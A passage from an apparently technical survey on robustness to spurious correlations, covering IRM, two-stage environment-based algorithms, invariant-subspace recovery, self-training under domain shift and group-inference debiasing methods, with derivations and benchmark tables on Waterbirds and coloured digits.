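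At low d, these methods had clearly better robust accuracy than ERM. Beyond about d = 100, they began to fit the training data perfectly, and their robust accuracy approached ERM's as d grew. IRM ended up almost identical to ERM. The two-stage algorithm remained robust and did not interpolate. Its second stage here penalised differences between the environments' losses instead of imposing the equal-score constraint.

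The simulation uses settings that the theorem does not cover. With these sample sizes and m = 1/(4√n), the last step of the proof requires T to be at least 37 times S, but the simulation used a ratio of 4. The paper also simulates θ₂ = −0.5, although the theorem requires θ₂ to be above −0.04 here. Interpolation therefore seems to cause failures under milder conditions than the proof requires.

The paper explains IRM separately. IRM's usual penalty is the squared slope of each environment's loss as all the scores are scaled by a common factor. On separable data with logistic loss, this slope vanishes along with the loss as the margin grows, so the penalty approaches zero whether or not the classifier is robust. Wald and colleagues prove that IRM with an additional squared-norm penalty approaches the max-margin direction as the norm penalty goes to zero. The proof covers only exact minimisers,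 so it does not establish where gradient descent ends up.

The Waterbirds experiments used logistic regression on between 50 and 2,500 random features of a pretrained network's output, with 25 repeats each. A penalty discouraged the classifier from missing a larger share of waterbirds on one background than on the other. In ordinary training, the penalty reduced this gap until the classifier began to interpolate, at around 1,000 features, and had no effect beyond that point. In the two-stage version, the penalty reduced the gap by an average of 20% in relative terms, regardless of the number of features.

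This experiment differs from the theorem in several ways. Both stages used the whole training set, and the reported measure was the gap between backgrounds rather than the robust error. Each environment contained only one background, so the background could not correlate with the label within an environment; instead, the proportion of waterbirds differed between environments. The result supports fitting many weights first and imposing the constraint on a few afterwards, but it does not test Proposition 2.

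### What the proof depends on

The impossibility result requires the signal directions to be random. If μ_c were fixed, a rule that always output μ_c would be robust without looking at the data. The result therefore applies to learners with no prior knowledge of where the spurious signal lies. A learner who knows the spurious coordinate can delete it and then interpolate the rest safely.

The construction also requires the dimension d to be at least of order n², so the sample ratio γ is at most of order 1/n. With 900 examples, n² is 810,000. The theorem does not cover n = d/2, where ERM does worse than guessing on the reversed test in the earlier calculations for model A.

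The signal strengths in the theorem depend on the margin m chosen at the start, and zero training error alone is not enough to cause the failure. For θ₂ = 0 and large enough d, the two-stage classifier can also classify every training example correctly, but its normalised margin is about (S/d)√(N₂/2), far below m. The causal signal is enough to achieve that small margin, but a margin of m requires fitting noise. The distinction is of little help when unregularised logistic regression is run to convergence, because that maximises the margin.

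Avoiding interpolation is not enough either. Averaging the examples in environment 1 and stopping there would keep the full spurious signal, whatever the training error. The algorithm succeeds because it also has environment labels and because θ₁ and θ₂ differ. If they were equal, nothing in the data would distinguish the spurious direction from the causal one.

### More than one spurious direction

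With k spurious directions, each environment has k coefficients instead of one. The two-stage idea still works if some combination of the environments' weight vectors cancels all k spurious parts and keeps some of the causal part. Cancelling the spurious parts means solving k equations, which generally requires k + 1 environments.

Suppose there are two spurious directions, and three environments have the coefficients (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Adding the weight vectors of the last two and subtracting that of the first removes both spurious parts and leaves μ_c. If the environments are equally large, the noise variance of the result is three times that of a single weight vector. With only the first two environments, both spurious parts cancel only if both weight vectors are multiplied by zero.

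The same number appears in the theory of IRM. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) use a version of model B in which the strength of the spurious noise may also vary between environments. They assume unlimited data from each environment and a linear representation. IRM then recovers the best causal-only classifier if there are more than k environments, except in degenerate cases. With k or fewer, and linearly independent spurious means, the solution with the lowest training loss always uses spurious features.

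For exactly k environments, Rosenfeld and colleagues prove their result by constructing a spurious feature that looks causal. Let μ_e be the spurious mean in environment e and σ_e² the variance of the spurious noise there. With k directions to combine, some unit vector p makes p·μ_e the same multiple of σ_e² in every environment. The best weight on the combined feature p·s is proportional to its mean divided by its variance, so it is the same in all k environments. The feature therefore satisfies IRM's invariance constraint, and using it lowers the training loss. In a new environment, p·μ_e need not be the same multiple of σ_e². Rosenfeld and colleagues also show that a classifier using only spurious features can satisfy IRM's constraint and make fewer errors than the best causal classifier in every training environment where the combined feature is strong enough.

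An earlier result, the main theorem in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, requires the number of environments to grow linearly with the number of parameters in the representation. The paper describes this requirement as pessimistic because two environments were often enough in its experiments.

A more direct method is to find the spurious directions and remove them. *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2022) does this with ISR-Mean, which computes the average input of the positive class in each environment. The causal part of this average is the same in every environment, so the averages differ only along spurious directions. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies, then recovers all k spurious directions from k + 1 environments. ISR-Mean projects these directions out and runs ERM on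 the rest.

A variant called ISR-Cov needs only two environments, however large k is. It compares the positive class's covariance matrices in the two environments. Their difference identifies the whole spurious subspace if the spurious noise is stronger in one environment than in the other. This method does not work in Model B because the noise has the same variance in every environment.

Having more classes can also reduce the number of environments needed. *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*, a 2023 extension of this work, shows that ⌈k/K⌉ + 1 environments are enough with K classes, since each class contributes its own set of differences. This requires the differences to be linearly independent across classes. In model B the two class means are mirror images, so the second class adds no independent differences and the requirement stays at k + 1.

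In simulations with five causal and five spurious features and 10,000 examples per environment, ISR-Mean matched the best causal classifier once there were more than five environments. ISR-Cov matched it with two environments when the noise variances differed. On Waterbirds, applying ISR-Mean to the features of an ERM-trained network raised worst-group accuracy from 63% to 76%, and applying ISR-Cov raised it to 82%. The gains were at most 1 percentage point for networks already trained with reweighting or group DRO.

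The guarantees assume unlimited data, and the impossibility result of Wald and colleagues applies to both methods. In the problems it covers, removing an estimated direction and then fitting a classifier with margin m still gives a robust error of at least one half. In principle, k + 1 environments identify the spurious directions, but the learner must also have enough examples in each environment and avoid interpolating in the final step.

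Two environments can be enough in a different causal model. *Causal Invariance Learning via Efficient Optimization of a Nonconvex Objective* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) studies regression in which the environments differ by random shifts added to the inputs. It gives a condition on the input distributions under which two environments identify the causal model, whatever the number of inputs. The method looks for a predictor with equal risk in both environments and allows an environment to have a negative weight, as the two-stage algorithm does when θ₂ = 0.5. The requirement of k + 1 environments is therefore specific to settings like model B, where only the average spurious signal changes.

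## Debiasing without group labels: what must be assumed

Data from two environments can reveal a spurious feature because its correlation with the label differs between them. With one labelled training distribution and no group labels, nothing in the data distinguishes a spurious feature from a causal one. A debiasing method must therefore rely on an assumption about how spurious features behave, and it can do harm when that assumption is false.

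### Two worlds with the same training data

Suppose the training inputs follow model B with θ = 1, so that their mean is y(μ₁ + μ₂) for two perpendicular signals μ₁ and μ₂. In world 1, μ₁ is causal and μ₂ reverses at test time. In world 2, the roles are swapped. The training distribution is the same in both worlds, so a learning method cannot behave differently in them.

The test inputs have mean y(μ₁ − μ₂) in world 1 and −y(μ₁ − μ₂) in world 2, so the test data in world 2 are the same as in world 1 but with every label flipped. Any classifier's error rates in the two worlds therefore add up to 100%, so a classifier with 2% error in one world has 98% error in the other.

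The conflict is milder if the correlation only vanishes. Let both signals have length 2 and the noise have variance 1. With unlimited data, ERM uses w = μ₁ + μ₂ and misclassifies 7.9% of examples in either world. Dropping μ₂ lowers the error to 2.3% in world 1 but raises it to 50% in world 2.

Differences in strength do not identify which features are spurious, because a single strong feature may be the causal one. *Let Samples Speak* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out that methods which treat simple features such as colour as spurious fail on coloured digits when the task changes from naming the digit to naming the colour. Whitening, which also needs no group labels, helps only if the spurious feature has the larger scale. Model A avoids this ambiguity by assuming that the label depends on the full input in the same way at test time as in training. Under that assumption, ERM needs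 only more data.

### Unlabelled data from the test distribution

We can use unlabelled test inputs to tell the two worlds apart if the correlation vanishes, because the inputs then cluster around ±μ₁ in world 1 and ±μ₂ in world 2. If the correlation reverses exactly, the inputs cluster at ±(μ₁ − μ₂) in both worlds, so they can't distinguish the two.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift*, analyse the case where the spurious correlation vanishes in the test data. Both labels are equally likely in this data, and the label determines the distribution of the d causal features x. The k spurious features s are Gaussian with mean zero and covariance Σ_s, independent of x and the label. A classifier with score f = w·x + v·s starts from weights learned on labelled training data. Self-training then uses gradient descent to lower the average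 of e^(−|f|) over unlabelled test inputs, rescaling the weights to length 1 after each step. This loss stands in for the entropy of the predicted label and is highest at f = 0, where the classifier is least certain. The procedure is equivalent to repeatedly labelling the inputs with the classifier's own predictions and taking one supervised step.

Nothing in this loss penalises v directly. But their main theorem states that v shrinks towards zero under three conditions:

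- The causal features come from a mixture of well-separated components, each with a single smooth peak that is neither too wide nor too narrow in any direction.
- The starting classifier has a low average loss on the test inputs, and its causal weights have length at least 1/2.
- The starting reliance u, with u² = vᵀΣ_s v, is below a constant of at most about 0.17.

The length of v then falls below ε after O(log(1/ε)) steps, and O(log(1/δ)/ε⁴) unlabelled examples are enough with probability 1 − δ. This sample count leaves out the dependence on the dimension d. For features of variance 1, the upper bound in the paper's appendix is roughly d²/ε⁴, which is probably loose.

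The proof treats the spurious part of the score as Gaussian noise with standard deviation u. Away from zero, e^(−|f|) is convex, so noise raises the average loss and gradient descent reduces u. Near zero the loss has a peak, and noise lowers the average loss by moving scores off it. Differentiating the average loss L gives the balance between the two effects:

∂L/∂u = u(L − 2p₀),

where p₀ is the density of the scores at zero. Gradient descent therefore shrinks the reliance when the average loss exceeds twice that density. Chen and colleagues give two examples where it does not. In one, the classifier ignores the causal features, so all the scores centre on zero. In the other, the classifier is extremely confident about most examples, which then contribute almost nothing to L, while a few near the boundary push u upwards. The conditions on the shape of the mixture rule out such gaps between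 confident and uncertain examples.

The starting accuracy that self-training needs depends on the scale of the spurious feature. Suppose there is one causal coordinate with mean 2y and variance 1, and unlimited unlabelled data. If the spurious feature also has variance 1, every weight vector of length 1 gives the score the same amount of noise, so the loss depends only on the causal weight. Self-training then succeeds from any start better than guessing, although a second theorem in the paper, for this kind of Gaussian data, requires a starting error below about 0.6%. If the spurious feature has standard deviation 3, the threshold, found numerically, is a starting error of about 21%. The error falls to 2.3% from any start below that threshold, but from a start above it the classifier ends up using only the spurious feature and its error rises to 50%.

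The paper's experiments show a similar divide. On photographs of faces, where hair colour tracked gender perfectly in training but not at test, self-training raised accuracy from 81% to 88%. On coloured digits, it raised accuracy from 82% to 91% when the training colour matched the digit 95% of the time. When the colour matched 97% of the time, the starting accuracy was only 72%, and self-training lowered it to 67%.

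In model B, the size of the training minority can decide whether self-training helps. Suppose the spurious part disagrees with the label in every unlabelled example, as it does in the training minority, a case the theorem does not cover. As before, S and T are the squared causal and spurious signals, and θ = 1 − 2n₋/n. Starting from the averaging classifier, self-training with unlimited unlabelled data moves towards the correct direction if S > θT and towards its exact opposite if S < θT. With S = 4 and θ = 0.9, the error falls from 44% to 0.2% when T = 4 but rises from 68% to 99.9% when T = 6. With S = 4 and T = 6, self-training helps only if the minority makes up more than about 17% of the training data.

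Performance here depends heavily on the number N of unlabelled examples and little on the number of training examples. If the correlation vanishes at test time, even averaging over N examples with perfectly predicted labels gives an error of Q(S/√(S + d/N)), so N has to be large compared with d/S. Self-training gets no useful signal from the inputs in Model A, because they form one Gaussian cloud centred at zero. The loss then falls as the variance of the score rises, so the weights rotate towards a large spurious feature.

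### Spurious features that are learned first

Many methods assume that a network learns the spurious feature early, so that minority examples stand out by their high loss. Fazla and Hashemi give conditions for this in a very wide network whose training follows a fixed neural tangent kernel. Their analysis assumes that

- the network's average output at the start is zero;
- the score is a sum of a causal part and a spurious part with separate parameters;
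- the spurious attribute a agrees with the label on a share α > 1/2 of the training examples;
- the kernel between examples i and j is β_c y_i y_j for the causal part and β_s a_i a_j for the spurious part.

The last assumption is based on spiked covariance models, in which a few strong directions carry all the signal. The constants β_c and β_s measure how easy each feature is to learn.

At the start, every example pulls the scores towards its label with the same average force. The causal pulls all agree, while the spurious pulls of the two groups partly cancel. The expected margin yf therefore starts to grow at the rate

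½[β_c + β_s(2α − 1)] for the majority and ½[β_c − β_s(2α − 1)] for the minority.

If β_s(2α − 1) > β_c, the minority's margin turns negative. For some time after the start, the loss at the expected margin is below log 2 for every majority example and above log 2 for every minority example. This difference in loss is temporary. Under the same condition, a second calculation of the margins' initial curvature, which approximates one average, shows that the minority's margin already begins to curve back upwards.

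When the causal feature is easier to learn, the losses of both groups fall. With α = 0.95, β_s = 3 and β_c = 1, the majority and minority margins initially change at rates of 1.85 and −0.85. Swapping the two strengths gives 1.95 and 1.05. The majority still improves faster, but ordinary differences between examples can hide the gap. Fazla and Hashemi also let the strengths vary by example, and a minority example's loss then rises only if its spurious signal is strong enough relative to its causal signal. For example, a clear picture of a waterbird on land may be learned before a blurred picture of one on water. If the strong feature is causal but imperfect, the high-loss examples are those whose labels disagree with it, including mislabelled ones, and giving them more weight shifts the classifier away from the causal feature.

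The kernel in this analysis has no noise directions, so the theorems say nothing about n or d. The averaging classifier in model B fills that gap. Each training example contributes to the weights, which adds about d/n to its own margin. The classifier misclassifies a minority example from its training set with probability

Q( (S − θT + d/n) / √(S + θ²T + d/n) ).

For S = T = 4 and a 5% minority, the classifier's error on minority training examples is 31% at n = d but only 0.6% at n = d/10, where it has memorised nearly all of them. Its error on new minority examples is about 45% in both cases. The learner can therefore use losses to identify the minority only if it records them early in training or on held-out data.

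The method of Fazla and Hashemi averages losses over all of training, a quantity that earlier work linked to memorisation. It trains a first network to rely on the shortcut by giving more weight to low-loss examples after each epoch, then trains a second network on what the first leaves unexplained. It clusters the first network's loss curves to identify likely minority examples and adds these to the selected subset first. It fills the remaining places with examples that span a range of causal difficulty, as measured by the second network.

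Ordinary ERM on a selected 10% of the data had the following worst-group accuracies, compared with class-balanced ERM on all of it:

| Dataset | ERM, all data | ERM, selected 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 81.2% | 91.9% |
| Coloured digits | 56.6% | 83.4% |
| MetaShift | 73.2% | 79.4% |
| UrbanCars | 66.0% | 84.3% |

Average accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 98.0% to 92.8%. The 10% figure also happens to suit that dataset, because minority examples make up about 5% of it and a selection that included them all would be almost perfectly balanced.

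### Minority examples that form clusters

Clustering methods look for the groups in a trained network's representation, the output of its second-to-last layer. The method of Li and colleagues, called NSF, compares each example's distance to the centre of its own class with its distance to the nearest other class. Their theorem uses an input made of a spurious coordinate Ba, a causal coordinate equal to y, and Gaussian noise. The class centres are ±((2α − 1)B, 1, 0), so the difference between the two squared distances is

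−4[1 + (2α − 1)B²ay].

This quantity is negative for every majority example and, if (2α − 1)B² > 1, positive for every minority example, in which case its sign recovers the groups exactly. Averaging the two subset means within a class gives the class centre that balanced data would have. NSF learns to rescale the features so that examples move towards these balanced centres, then trains a new classifier on the rescaled features.

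Although Li and colleagues present this assumption as independent of the task, their method still requires the spurious feature to be stronger than the causal one, because its threshold is the same as Fazla and Hashemi's with β_s = B² and β_c = 1. Exact recovery also requires a noiseless causal coordinate. If that coordinate is noisy, difficult majority examples also land near the wrong centre. For two equal classes, the nearest-centre rule is essentially the averaging classifier, so memorisation hides minority examples in the same way when d/n is large.

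NSF improved worst-group accuracy over ERM by an average of 20% across four image and text tasks and one medical dataset. A successor, CHORD, addresses noise in the clusters. *Let Samples Sing in Chorus* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that a spurious attribute may blend with other variation in one representation but stand out in another. CHORD therefore proposes groups from several pretrained networks and from a whitened copy of the original features. It then tests each proposal in the original representation by suppressing the difference between the proposed groups. It treats examples that return to their own class centre as minority candidates and gives them more weight when training a new final layer. On four standard benchmarks, CHORD had the highest worst-group accuracy among the compared methods that use no information about the bias.

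Both methods freeze the network below the final layer, so the spurious attribute stays in the representation. It can stay there even when the network is trained with group labels. *BiasFlow* (Deng, Lin and Yang, 2026) took a network trained by group DRO, which had a worst-group accuracy of 86.3% on CelebA, and fitted a new final layer to the biased data. Worst-group accuracy fell to 40.7%, compared with 40.0% for ERM.

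### When wrong groups undo the gain

Once a method has inferred the groups, it can rebalance them as if they were known. Suppose it correctly flags a fraction h of the n₋ minority examples as minority and mistakenly flags a fraction f of the n₊ majority examples, with errors random within each group. False flags outnumber true ones when f exceeds h·n₋/n₊, which is 4.2% if h = 80% and the minority is 5% of the data.

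Let F be the number of flagged examples, π the share of them that really belong to the minority, and c the share of minority examples among the rest. Drawing F examples from the rest gives a balanced set of n′ = 2F examples, in which the average product of attribute and label is θ′ = 1 − π − c. For the averaging classifier in model B, this lowers the minority's error exactly when

(S − θ′T)/√(S + θ′²T + d/n′) > (S − θT)/√(S + θ²T + d/n).

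Take the earlier subsampling example, with S = T = 4 and a 5% minority, and set n = d = 1,000:

| Groups | Examples flagged | Remaining correlation θ′ | Minority error | Majority error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ERM) | – | 0.90 | 44% | 0.4% |
| Known exactly | 50 | 0 | 14% | 14% |
| h = 80%, f = 1% | 50 | 0.18 | 19% | 11% |
| h = 80%, f = 5% | 88 | 0.53 | 28% | 3% |
| h = 80%, f = 20% | 230 | 0.81 | 40% | 0.7% |

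In the row with f = 5%, 94% of the examples are assigned to the right group, but more than half of the flagged examples belong to the majority, and about half of the gain is lost. With a weaker spurious signal of T = 1.6, the inferred groups raise the minority's error from 15% to 16% even at f = 1%, while exact groups would reduce it to 14%.

### Choosing settings without group labels

A method that trains without group labels may still use them to decide how many examples to flag or how long to train. Average accuracy on validation data from the training distribution is a poor substitute for these labels because it favours models that rely on the spurious feature. The comparison by Fazla and Hashemi separates the use of group labels in training from their use in choosing such settings. Just Train Twice gives more weight to the examples that a first model misclassifies. EIIL infers environments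 from a first model's predictions, and GEORGE clusters the first model's representation.

| Method | Group labels on validation data | Waterbirds | Coloured digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just Train Twice | Yes | 86.0% | 74.0% |
| Last-layer retraining | Yes | 92.1% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | No | 77.2% | 72.8% |
| GEORGE | No | 76.2% | 76.4% |
| Fazla and Hashemi | No | 91.9% | 83.4% |

The worst-group accuracies in the first four rows come from earlier papers, so differences in training may explain part of the gaps. CHORD's rule for admitting its whitened features uses neither group labels nor test scores.

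Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation*, replace group labels with inferred environments. Their method, EVaLS, retrains the last layer on equal numbers of high-loss and low-loss held-out examples from each class. It uses EIIL to split a separate part of the validation data into two environments, then chooses the number of retraining examples that gives the best accuracy in the worst environment. On datasets with spurious correlations, the share of minority examples within a class differed between the two environments by an average of 28.7 percentage points, enough to penalise a classifier that fails on the minority. Both retraining and selection rely on the assumption that the first model's mistakes are a sign of spurious features.

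Group labels can also identify the wrong shortcut. Ghaznavi and colleagues built a dataset with two independent spurious attributes and supplied labels for only one. Methods that used less group information were better at reducing reliance on both attributes.
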